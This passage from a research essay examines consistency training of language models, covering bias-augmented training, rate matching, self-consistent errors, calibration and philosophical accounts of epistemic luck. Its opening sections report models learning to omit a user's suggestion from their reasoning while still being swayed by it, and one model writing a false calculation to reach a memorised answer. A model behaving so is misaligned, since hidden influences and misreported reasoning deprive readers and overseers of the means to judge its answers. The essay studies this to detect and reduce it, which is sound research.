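Bias-augmented training can also make a suggestion's influence harder to detect. The model learns to reproduce a clean response, which never mentions a suggestion because the prompt that produced it didn't contain one. The model may therefore learn to leave the suggestion out of its reasoning more reliably than it learns to ignore the suggestion when deciding on an answer.

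Han and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B after bias-augmented training. The question was about the effect of inflation on saving, and someone had inserted "THE ANSWER IS C". The model wrote that inflation makes households save more and answered C, without mentioning the inserted sentence. The correct answer was that inflation discourages saving.

Readers can better judge whether to trust an answer when the model's reasoning mentions the user's suggestion. If the reasoning includes "the user thinks it is C", they can ask the question again without the suggestion. If the suggestion still influences the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, readers can't tell when a right answer depended on the user suggesting the right option.

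In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how common this is. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to ignore one cue, a written argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models with that cue and five others on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. For questions where adding a cue had switched the answer to the suggested one, they counted how often the response mentioned the cue in any way.

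After bias-augmented training, both models mentioned the cue much less often for the kind of cue they had trained on, and also on average across the other five kinds. Models trained the same way on pairs of clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before, so the cues in the training pairs caused the drop.

After training, responses that switch to the suggested answer may mention the cue less often because a larger share of the switches happen by chance. Imran and colleagues took one response to each prompt, and on questions this hard some answers change by chance. If training removes many of the switches that the cue caused, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and we would not expect a response to mention a cue that did not affect it. But this cannot explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B. On the five other cues, its average rate of switching to the suggested answer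 did not fall significantly, while its mentions of the cues did. That is the best evidence so far that this training can hide a cue's influence without removing it.

Chua and colleagues read 1,040 GPT-3.5 Turbo answers that followed a cue and found no mention of most kinds of cue. When the cue was a user's suggestion, 4% of the answers mentioned it before training and none did afterwards. Models that write out longer reasoning mention such influences more often, so training could reduce these mentions by more.

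The remedy that Imran and colleagues propose, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. Let $p_{\text{cued}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ be the shares of responses that choose the suggested option, and let $T$ be 1 for a response that chooses it and 0 for any other. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns

$$r = -(p_{\text{cued}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T - p_{\text{cued}}).$$

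Suppose the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that chooses it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. The model therefore learns to choose the option less often, and the rewards shrink to zero as the two rates approach each other. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model isn't penalized for writing that the user favours that option and then explaining why it is wrong.

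Rate matching reduced switching less than bias-augmented training did on the kind of cue used in training. On the other five kinds, it did equally well for Llama and better for GPT-OSS-20B. Neither model mentioned any of those five cues significantly less often, and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned them more often on average. But GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often, so rate matching does not fully prevent a drop in mentions. Imran and colleagues note that rewarding only final answers can still change a model's reasoning indirectly. They also counted indirect references as mentions, which someone who did not know what to look for might miss.

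Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, but it used 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 responses. Bias-augmented training used 4,096 examples.

The reward also does not depend on which answer is correct. It compares only how often the model chooses the suggested option, so replacing one unsuggested wrong answer with another does not change the reward. On the questions without cues, Llama was right 13% of the time before training, 16% after bias-augmented training and 18% after rate matching. The figures for GPT-OSS-20B were 11%, 14% and 10%. These differences are within the margin of error, so neither method measurably improved the model's answers to questions without cues, which both methods used as their standard.

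## Wrong answers that no longer vary

An answer that changes when someone asks again is a warning, like reasoning that mentions the user's suggestion, and consistency training removes it by design. In the made-up example of 100 questions, suppose a user asks each question in all ten wordings and discards any answer that varies. Before training, the user keeps 70 answers, of which 50 are right (71%). After training, no answers vary, so the user keeps all 100. In the first set, 70% of these are right, almost the same share as before, but in the harder set only 60% are.

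Automatic error detectors rely on the same warning. One of the best known, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The detector randomly samples several answers to the same question. Another model then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" count as one answer. If a share $p_j$ of the answers falls into group $j$, the semantic entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, illustrate it with the capital of Canada. If a model answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once, the entropy is 1.5, and the model is probably guessing. The entropy is zero if all four answers mean Ottawa, but also if all four mean Toronto.

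### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of the Toronto kind, which they call self-consistent errors. They took each model's answer to a question with random sampling off, then drew 15 more with it on. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing as the first, they counted the error as self-consistent. They counted all other wrong first answers as inconsistent, or variable, errors.

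One study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

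They then measured how well several detectors could tell wrong answers from right ones. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen wrong answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Variable errors | Self-consistent errors |
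|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal signals | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so a detector that measures disagreement can't pick them out. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because some right answers vary and so look more suspicious than the errors. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't count agreement between samples, yet all of them did worse on self-consistent errors. So even inside the model, a repeated error looks more like a right answer than a variable error does.

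A second model helps detect wrong answers without answering the question itself. It processes the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on its internal signals estimates whether the answer is wrong. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88, while two 3-billion-parameter models raised it to 0.84 and 0.85. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best results came from using only the second model's signals. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the additional knowledge stored in larger models.

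Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama is five times larger and could presumably answer some of the questions correctly, but the low overlap also suggests that many such errors depend on how a particular model was trained.

The study shows how hard self-consistent errors are to detect, but it did not apply consistency training to any of these models, so it doesn't show that such training produces more of these errors. One reason to expect that it does is that the model's wrong answers became more consistent in He and colleagues' run on 32 hard problems. A model that reliably agrees with a user's wrong divisor is also making an error that doesn't vary.

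### Confidence before and after training

The most direct measurements come from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They had models state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. In one version of their training, the majority vote served as the answer key for both the answer and the confidence. With $z = 1$ for an attempt that matched the majority and $z = 0$ for any other, the reward was

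$$r = z - (c - z)^2.$$

In the earlier geometry example, the answer 12 won with four of the eight votes. An attempt ending in 12 gets the highest reward if it states 100% confidence, even though half of the attempts ended in other answers.

This training raised accuracy by 1 to 15 points in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The next table shows its effect on stated confidence, again scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that a right answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one.

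| | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Results on mathematics were mixed. On factual questions, confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right in all four cases, and in three of them it ended up close to guessing. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from about 10% to 11%. Assuming it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence rose from roughly 93% to 96%. A plausible reason is that these models were wrong on most of the factual questions, so most of the answers that won the vote were wrong, and training still rewarded full confidence in them.

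Some of these differences may be noise, since Zhang and colleagues report two different HotpotQA scores, 0.82 and 0.74, for another of their methods with the same model. The experiment also trained the model's stated confidence on the votes, unlike ordinary majority-vote training.

Their proposed solution, that other method, still rewards the majority answer, but it trains the model to state a confidence equal to the share of attempts that gave the same answer. Each question's shares come from a stored record that starts with the original model's attempts and moves only 1% of the way towards new ones after each pass through the questions. On a question that the model first got right 55% of the time, it would learn to give one answer every time and to state a confidence of about 55%. The scores rose above those of the untrained model in all eight combinations, to between 0.74 and 0.91. So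 the original variation contained information about which answers were right, and a developer can save that information before training removes it. The method can't flag errors that the model made every time from the start, because their share is already 100%.

### Training on a model's own answers without a vote

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested self-labels in their simplest form. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions once each, trained it on those answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. On 600 multiple-choice questions, accuracy hardly changed (57.3% before, 56.7% after), and neither did the AUROC of the model's confidence (0.711 before, 0.704 after), but the model became more confident overall. Among the fifth of its answers that it was most confident in, which a user would be least likely to check, the share that were right fell from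 86.7% to 80.0%, or about eight more errors in 120 answers.

Training on one's own answers need not have this effect. In the earlier two-answer example, each right answer that the model trains on raises its log-odds by $1-p$, and each wrong one lowers them by $p$. If the model trains on a single random answer of its own, the average push is

$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0.$$

A majority vote upsets this balance by replacing the less common answers with the most common one. Sumit and colleagues used no vote, but they departed from the ideal procedure by training the model on each answer twice and leaving out the least likely words when sampling. When they removed both features, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat over the same rounds in which it had fallen by 60%, though they ran that version only once. In another single run, keeping only the half of the answers that the model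 was most confident in made it overconfident, whereas keeping a random half left its overall confidence about right.

The researchers could correct the overall level of confidence without an answer key by rescaling it until the model was as uncertain on average as a calibrated version of the original. Rescaling can't, in general, move wrong answers below right ones in the confidence ranking, so it doesn't fix the problem in the fifth of answers the model was most confident about.

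Mathematics models trained by majority vote show a related change. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that between steps 8 and 20 of one run, the votes became steadily more concentrated while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat. The same level of agreement was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer at step 20 than at step 8.

Consistency rewards may not be the main cause of overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-4B and concluded that reinforcement learning in general produces overconfidence, while ordinary training on example answers tends to produce good calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) traces the same problem to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Self-improvement doesn't always worsen calibration, either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that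 models grew more overconfident when they repeatedly revised their own answers, but that fine-tuning improved one model's calibration and worsened another's.

None of these studies counted self-consistent errors or tested semantic entropy before and after consistency training. A suitable experiment would train one copy of a model on majority votes, a second on a consistency loss across wordings and a third on an answer key. The third copy would show how much of any change comes from training on these questions at all. Before and after training, the researchers would sample every question 16 times, as Tan and colleagues did, and record whether each variable error had become a right answer or a self-consistent error. They would also need to score the detectors on all errors together, because separate scores for variable and self-consistent errors would hide a shift from one kind to the other.

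Li and colleagues ran roughly the reverse experiment, training models to vary their answers more, because Llama-3-8B had given the same answer ten times on about 12% of the reading-test questions it got wrong. They first trained the models on several correct, differently worded answers to each question, then rewarded varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. Variation in meaning increased mainly where the models were wrong. Across three models and three sets of questions, the full training raised the score of semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.04 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These modest gains suggest that training can restore some of the variation that signals a wrong answer, as well as remove it.

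### Answers that should have changed

Stability can also be a fault when a small edit changes the question. A model that has learned to ignore differences between similar inputs may ignore one that changes the correct answer.

Researchers first studied this problem in image recognition. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined models trained to keep the same answer when someone slightly altered an image of a handwritten digit. Changing only 20 pixels made a 3 look like a 5 to people, but such models still answered 3. For 87% of test images, one model was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the original digit's label after any change within a set limit. The researchers altered images by hand within that limit, and people saw a different digit in 88% of them. The model agreed with people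 on only 12% of the altered images, because the guarantee held even when the digit had changed.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that there is no easy way to set the limit correctly. If someone had a measure of distance by which two images of the same digit were always closer than images of different digits, they could identify any image by comparing it with one labelled example of each digit. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as recognising digits. This qualifies the argument by Pres and colleagues that it is often easier to say how two answers should relate than which answer is right. That is often true for a particular pair, but a rule that covers every pair would supply nearly all the right answers.

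Changing a single word in a question can change the correct answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models of the time 50 programming problems with words such as "max" and "min" swapped. They ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems, and about 46% still passed, which suggests that the models had solved the familiar problem instead of the altered one. Versions of the models that reasoned at length did no better. The figure is rough, since some swaps may not have changed the correct program, and some programs may have failed because they were faulty, not because they followed the new wording. The models also passed 85% of the time after most of a problem's description was deleted, as long as the function's name remained. Ismailov and Asanova report deleting 90% of the description, but the procedure they describe, removing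 a tenth of the remaining text ten times, would delete only about 65%.

Memory of familiar problems probably explains much of this. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) edited 279 difficult mathematics problems and found that models often applied a memorised technique without checking that it still fitted. *ReverseMath* (2026) reversed problems to make a different quantity the unknown, and some models still gave the original answer. One model correctly calculated the new answer as −1, rejected it on the grounds that a number of feet couldn't be negative, and wrote a false calculation that led back to the old answer, 20. Models gave the original answer less often on newer benchmarks, which they are less likely to have seen in training.

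*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the problem more cleanly, using 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions that are nearly identical but differ in the evidence that decides between two diseases. It measures how often a model that diagnoses the first patient correctly gives the second patient the same diagnosis, which is now wrong. Physicians judged 96% of a sample of 1,500 pairs to be sound. The strongest models were accurate on the first patients but often failed on the second. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms in more than 35% of its errors.

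These language experiments tested ordinary models, so they don't show that consistency training makes the fault worse. The closest evidence comes from the chest X-ray models, where nearly all of one adapter's stable right answers stayed the same without the X-ray. Training only on pairs that should get the same answer doesn't reward a model for responding to the edits in *MedEinst*. Adding pairs that should get different answers would, but when Zafar and colleagues tried to reward such changes in a medical model, the attempt partly backfired.

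## Whether luck in training keeps a stable answer from being knowledge

Suppose two copies of a model train on their own majority votes. They get the same questions in the same order and differ only in the random numbers that determine which attempts they sample. On one yes/no question, both start out right in 55% of attempts. After training, the first copy gives the right answer every time, in every wording, and the second gives the wrong answer just as reliably. Rewording the question wouldn't reveal how the first copy came to its answer, because a model that had learned the answer from a good reference book would respond the same way.

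Such cases may be common. In the earlier calculation, a question that started at 55% ended on the wrong answer in about one run in five when the training steps were large. Different models also share few of their stable errors (9.6% between Qwen and Llama), so many stable answers probably depend on accidents of a particular model's training.

We can ask whether the first copy knows the answer without deciding whether models have beliefs. The question is whether the answer has what a person's true belief would need to be knowledge. Philosophers' work on luck supports two opposite verdicts.

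### Luck in getting the evidence

*In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) gives the example of Peter, who happens to walk past two senior colleagues and clearly hears them say that the firm will cut its budget by 5%. If he had passed a minute later, he would have heard nothing, but he still knows about the cut. Engel calls this evidential luck. Peter is lucky to have the evidence, but given that evidence, it is no accident that his belief is true.

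The same kind of luck can occur in training. Suppose a developer trains two models on random samples of the web, and only the first sample includes a reliable biography of a minor composer. The first model then gives the composer's correct birthplace however the question is worded, while the second gives a wrong one. The first model's answer depended on which sample it was trained on, much as Peter's belief depended on when he walked past, but that sample contained a good source for the answer.

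Luck in having an ability also seems compatible with knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is shot in the head, where the bullet narrowly misses every region she needs for thought. She is extremely lucky to be able to know anything, but she can still know many things, including that someone shot her. By analogy, a model that came out of training with an unusually good memory for geography could know capitals, even if most training runs would have produced a model with a worse memory.

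Hamid Vahid partly disagrees. He holds that luck in one's evidence prevents knowledge when one could easily have held the same belief without justification. This is hard to accept. As the encyclopedia points out, it would mean that the bank teller doesn't know who robbed her, since she could easily have been looking into her cash drawer when the mask slipped.

### When chance picks the answer

In a variant of Peter's story, he hears that there will be a cut but can't make out whether it is 5% or 9%. He tosses a coin, settles on 5%, and soon forgets about the coin. From then on he says "5%" however anyone asks him. He is right and consistent, but he doesn't know the size of the cut, because the coin gave him no evidence about it. Repeating the answer until it is second nature doesn't turn his guess into knowledge, because memory can only preserve knowledge he already had.

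The first copy of the model is in nearly the same position. Both copies leaned slightly towards the right answer, and they differed only because of the random draw of attempts. If a lean of 55% is all the evidence there was, then the answer is true mostly by luck given that evidence, which is veritic luck.

The coin toss can still count against Peter's knowing the answer, even though it is over, his memory is now firm, and nothing that could easily happen from here on would make him say 9%. Safety theorists can't hold the whole past fixed. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked just as red, Sally doesn't know that the shoes are red, even though the owner chose them before she arrived.

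In both versions of Peter's story, and in both kinds of training, chance came first and a stable answer followed. The cases differ in whether what fixed the answer depended on the truth. If the composer had been born somewhere else, a reliable biography would have given that place, and the model would have learned it instead. But a majority vote picks the answer the model already tends to give, regardless of which answer is correct.

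The model's leanings may respond to the truth, since they come from a large amount of text that people mostly wrote to be accurate. But a lean of only 55% shows little of this responsiveness.

Requiring that each answer would have changed if the facts had been different is too strict a test for knowledge. Pritchard describes Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute and believes a few moments later that it is in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged, but most people think he knows it. Similarly, a model that finished training in spring would still name the old capital if a government moved it in summer. That alone is no reason to deny that the model's answer is knowledge while the capital stays where it is.

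Engel (2021), in *Evidence, Epistemic Luck, Reliability, and Knowledge*, uses an example from Avram Hiller and Ram Neta to argue that safety misses the kind of luck that prevents knowledge. Smith has misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. She infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Guinevere, whose name she picks at random, will not win a Grammy. Guinevere has no musical talent, so the inferred belief is true in every near possibility, but its truth has nothing to do with Smith's evidence. Engel concludes that the luck that prevents knowledge lies in the connection between evidence and fact, which a condition on beliefs alone can't capture. A broader version of safety might still deny that Smith's belief is knowledge, since the same evidence also leads her to the false belief that Jones owns a Ford.

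### Lucky runs and lucky answers

Imagine that each of 100 questions about capitals comes out right in 80% of training runs. This could happen in two very different ways.

| | Runs succeed or fail as a whole | Each answer varies separately |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that get a given question right | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers in one run | 100 in four runs out of five, 0 in the other | About 80 in every run |
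| If one answer is right, chance that another answer in the same run is right | 100% | About 80% |

In the first case, a lucky run gives the model an ability, whereas in the second the model needs separate luck to get each answer right. A developer couldn't tell the two cases apart by looking at one question across many runs, but could by asking a single model about other capitals.

Even when a training run succeeds as a whole, some may deny that the model's stable answers are knowledge. In Hirvelä's example, Tom happens to pick the one working thermometer from a box of faulty ones. It gets every reading right, but Hirvelä still denies that Tom knows his temperature. Tom seems to have a weaker claim to knowledge than the woman with the bullet wound, perhaps because a faulty thermometer would have given him a false belief, whereas a slightly different bullet would have left her with no beliefs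 at all. A failed training run is usually more like the faulty thermometer, since the model still gives answers.

Tom could have tested his thermometer in melting ice and thrown it away if it didn't read zero. A developer can do much the same by scoring several training runs against an answer key on similar questions and keeping the most accurate. The choice of model then depends on the truth, even though training was partly random. Keeping the most self-consistent run would not achieve this. Testing would also not help much in the second case, where every run scores about 80 and none is reliably better.

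It is less clear how much a rare bad run should count. Pritchard argues that a possibility's closeness does not depend on its probability. Lottie has a lottery ticket with odds of a million to one against it, and after the draw she concludes from those odds that it lost. Luttie also has a ticket, and she concludes that it lost after reading the result in a reliable newspaper. Newspapers misprint results more than once in a million times, yet Luttie knows that her ticket lost and Lottie doesn't. Pritchard's explanation is that a few balls falling differently would have made Lottie wrong, while a misprint would have required several careful people to make mistakes.

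A random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices) is much like those balls. By Pritchard's standard, an answer that goes wrong in one run out of 200 may still be unsafe if only the seed has to change. An answer from a carefully checked key may be safe even if such keys contain errors more often than that. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that the standard favours the newspaper, since a small technical fault in the printing might be less of a change than seven balls landing elsewhere. Developers also have a practical reason to prefer the proportion of bad runs, since they can measure it. But Pritchard's example helps show, as the proportion does not, that smaller training steps make the votes follow the model's leanings more closely without connecting those leanings any better to the truth.

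### Answers that could not have been false

Suppose the question in the opening example was whether 97 is prime. Because 97 is necessarily prime, the first copy's "yes" would count as safe under the simple versions of safety, just as the answer from Paige's broken calculator did. The second copy's "no" doesn't change this, since it expresses a different belief. Pritchard and Williamson avoid this result by also counting errors about other propositions.

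The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the narrow requirement local reliability and the wider one global reliability. Its example is Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads that oranges are fruits, and the second that America is a province of Australia. Pat doesn't know that oranges are fruits, however firmly she believes it. She is in the same position as Ben, who memorised a textbook whose author had guessed half the values.

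Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk virtue epistemology*, argues that someone seeking knowledge wants to avoid a basis that leads to false belief. Any false belief that comes from the basis is then relevant, whatever its subject, so an error about Australia can count against a belief about oranges. A failure to form a belief is not relevant in this way. He describes someone who remembers the date of the Battle of Hastings perfectly well but on some days doubts herself and gives no answer. Her hesitation doesn't stop her from knowing the date on the days when she does answer.

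A measure of consistency should account for mismatches that involve no error. If a model answers "Canberra" to nine wordings of a question and "I'm not sure" to the tenth, its answers differ, but none is wrong. Training that removes this variation makes the model more consistent without making its right answers any safer.

The wider condition also rules out right answers from the model that answers yes to everything. Even the simple versions of safety ruled these out for X-rays, because the patient's lungs could have been different, but they don't for arithmetic. The model answers yes when asked whether 97 is prime, which could not be false, but it also answers yes for 91, which is 7 × 13. It makes little sense to ask whether training would have produced another answer if 97 had not been prime, so one has to look at a number like 91 to see whether the answers depend on the truth.

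### One network and many possible methods

To count the errors made on the same basis, we need a way to decide which answers share a basis. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Engel illustrates it with an indigo bunting he sees at his bird feeder. The process that produced his belief that the bird is there can be accurately described as human vision, his own vision, his vision with glasses or his vision at a distance, and each has a different success rate. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman thought the prospects of finding a rule for choosing among these descriptions were "hopeless", and Engel agrees. Williamson accepts that safety theorists have the same problem.

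The success rate of an answer's basis depends on how the basis is described, which is particularly awkward for a language model because one network produces every answer. When the network outputs "Paris" as the capital of France, it is recalling a fact, naming a capital and naming a country's best-known city, any of which could count as the basis. Even "answering a factual question" has no single success rate, since GPT-4.1 was right about twice as often on TruthfulQA as on SimpleQA. If the basis is "answering this very question", every stable right answer has a success rate of 100%.

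Williamson distinguishes the bases of beliefs very finely, and allows them to differ without the believer noticing. Someone who backs away from a pencil on a desk goes from seeing it clearly to guessing, with no noticeable moment of change, and the guesses at the end don't undermine what the person knew at the start. For a network, the natural counterpart is to group answers by the internal process that produces them. Saynova and colleagues found signs that the process differs between memorised facts and answers that came from the phrasing of the prompt. Such evidence can separate some methods, but researchers still have to decide how similar two processes must be to count as one method.

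*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model can simply report its method. When language models tuned a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine), their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. When they tuned the settings of a learning program, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. The combined swing of 61 points has a wide 95% interval, from 33 to 91, and covers only two tasks. But the explanations were coherent in both tasks, so coherence did not show that an explanation gave the real reason for a success. Chacón Sartori connects the compiler result with epistemic luck.

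The description of the basis for an answer shouldn't depend on which answers are right. Describing the basis as "saying yes to questions whose answer is yes" would make the always-yes model infallible, even though the model does nothing different on those questions. "Naming the best-known city in countries where it is the capital" has the same flaw.

One can also try several reasonable groupings and see whether the answer counts as safe under each. The choice of grouping hardly matters if a model is right about 99% of European capitals and 98% of all capitals. But if it is right about 99% of European capitals and 40% of the rest, whether "Paris" is safe may depend on a choice that nobody knows how to justify.

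### The hidden helper

A belief can meet even the wider version of the safety condition and still seem not to be knowledge. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012), Temp learns the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever he looks at it, a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating to match the reading. All of Temp's beliefs about the temperature are true, and none could easily have been false. But Pritchard argues that Temp doesn't know the temperature, because the helper is changing it to fit his beliefs, when his beliefs should be responding to the temperature. No version of safety excludes this case, since safety requires only that belief and fact match across near possibilities, regardless of which is adjusted to fit the other.

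Majority-vote training has part of this structure. The self-label corresponds to the room's temperature because it is set to match the answers the model already gives, so the model comes to agree with it almost perfectly. But the helper makes Temp's beliefs true by changing the real temperature, while a model's vote for Sydney doesn't make Sydney the capital of Australia. The training only makes the model's answers match its labels. A full parallel would be a shop whose staff close at whatever time its chatbot tells customers, so that the chatbot would be right even if it gave random times.

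Supervised training runs in the right direction, because it changes the answer to fit the fact. Somebody finds out that Australia's capital is Canberra and writes it in an answer key, and training changes the model's answer until it matches. An outside party still makes the model right, but the model keeps what it learned after the trainer leaves, and may be able to use it on questions the trainer never asked. Temp's next reading, by contrast, will probably be wrong if the helper leaves.

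### Success that comes from an ability

Pritchard's remedy is to define knowledge as a safe true belief that a person's own cognitive abilities produce, so that the person deserves a significant share of the credit for being safely right. He defines an ability as a reliable belief-forming disposition that works together with the person's other dispositions. In his example, Alvin has a brain lesion that makes him believe he has a brain lesion. The belief is bound to be true, but it is not knowledge because Alvin deserves no credit for it. A model could be in Alvin's position if fine-tuning happened to make it say "I have been fine-tuned".

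A person can know something without deserving most of the credit for being right. In one example, Jenny arrives in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. Her informant deserves most of the credit for her true belief, but she would have ignored someone who was obviously confused, and Pritchard thinks that is enough for her to know the way. By the same standard, a model could know facts that it learned from other people's documents, as long as it has some ability of its own to recall and use them.

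It is harder to say what would show such an ability in a model. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. Their version of the virtue definition requires that truthfulness alone motivate whatever causes the model's belief, and they describe how to test for this as an open question. They suggest tracing answers back to training data, or finding internal differences between recalling a fact and guessing it. They also discuss work that excludes facts a model still predicts correctly when essential parts of the input are missing. This method resembles taking away the X-ray, and it would exclude every right answer of the always-yes model.

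The ability requirement distinguishes between answers that have the same consistency score. If a model gave the right answer in 95% of attempts and training raised this to 100%, the answer probably still comes from what the model learned in pretraining. The same may be true of an answer that went from wrong to right because the model trained on its votes about other questions, if that training improved its mathematics in general. But if the model started at 55% and a run of lucky votes raised this to 100%, the answer has little to do with any ability. It is like Peter's "5%", and would still be like it if a later accident made the answer impossible to change.

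Some critics doubt that the requirement does what Pritchard wants. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that it fails to guarantee the right direction of fit between belief and fact. Comparing Temp with Jenny shows the difficulty. Temp reads the dial carefully and would presumably notice if it were blank, so he uses his abilities too. In both cases, someone else is mostly responsible for the belief being true. The obvious difference is that Jenny's informant is responding to where the streets are. Perhaps the requirement should cover the whole chain that leads to a belief, including the informant or the answer key as well as the believer's abilities.

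### If knowledge does not need safety

So far the argument has assumed that knowledge must be safe. Juan Comesaña denies this with a story about a Halloween party. Andy has hired Judy to direct guests to his house, but he wants to keep Michael away. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the usual directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to another house. Juan considers dressing as Michael but decides against it. Judy tells him where the party is, and he believes her. If he had worn the costume, Judy would have given him the same directions, and they would have been false. Comesaña thinks Juan still knows where the party is.

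Pritchard replies that Juan doesn't know. He thinks people are inclined to say that Juan does because the case looks like Peter's chance overhearing. But Peter was in an excellent position to learn about the cut, while Juan depended on an informant whose directions could easily have been false. *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) argues instead that the story is not a counterexample to one of Sosa's later versions of safety, though that version isn't sufficient for knowledge either.

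Tomas Bogardus, in *Knowledge Under Threat* (2014), thinks that the party story and two similar cases fail for the same reason. Each shows that someone was at risk of error just before forming a belief, which doesn't imply that the person formed the belief unsafely. He offers his own case, in which the risk is present while the belief is being formed. Someone reads the time from an extremely accurate atomic clock. A nearby radioactive isotope could decay at any moment and stop the clock, but it hasn't decayed yet. The clock is working perfectly, so the reader seems to know the time, although she could easily have been wrong.

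In *Is Safety in Danger?*, Broncano-Berrocal replies that safety has to be judged relative to a method, and that facts outside the believer's mind help determine which method it is. On that view, reading a working clock and reading a stopped one can be two methods, and errors with the second don't make the first unsafe. The problem is that if methods are distinguished this finely, looking at Russell's stopped clock at noon might also count as a different method from looking at it five minutes later, and then his reader's belief would be safe. *Non-Reductive Safety* concludes from new examples that safety, as usually formulated, is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge, and recommends a simpler condition that allows safety to be defined partly in terms of knowledge. Such a condition might be correct, but nobody could use it as an independent test of a model.

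This dispute affects what consistency training can achieve. Suppose a model learned from a good source that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but would say Sydney if the user added "I think it's Sydney". A user considers adding this but decides against it, much as Juan decided against the costume, and the model says Canberra. (The party story differs in that the fact would have changed, rather than the answer.) If Pritchard is right, the model's answer isn't knowledge, and training the model to ignore suggestions could remove the obstacle. If Comesaña's verdict applies here too, the answer may already be knowledge. The training would still be useful because the model would give more users the right answer.

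One could use Bogardus's point about timing to argue that differences between training runs don't make the finished model's answer unsafe, since the risk of ending up with the wrong answer is over by the time a user asks the question. But Peter's coin toss is over too, and he still doesn't know the size of the cut. Anyone who leaves past risks out of safety has to explain his lack of knowledge some other way, and the natural explanation is that neither an ability nor good evidence led him to say 5%. That explanation applies equally to the first copy of the model. So giving up the safety requirement might allow some unstable answers to count as knowledge, but it wouldn't turn a stable answer that chance had selected into knowledge.
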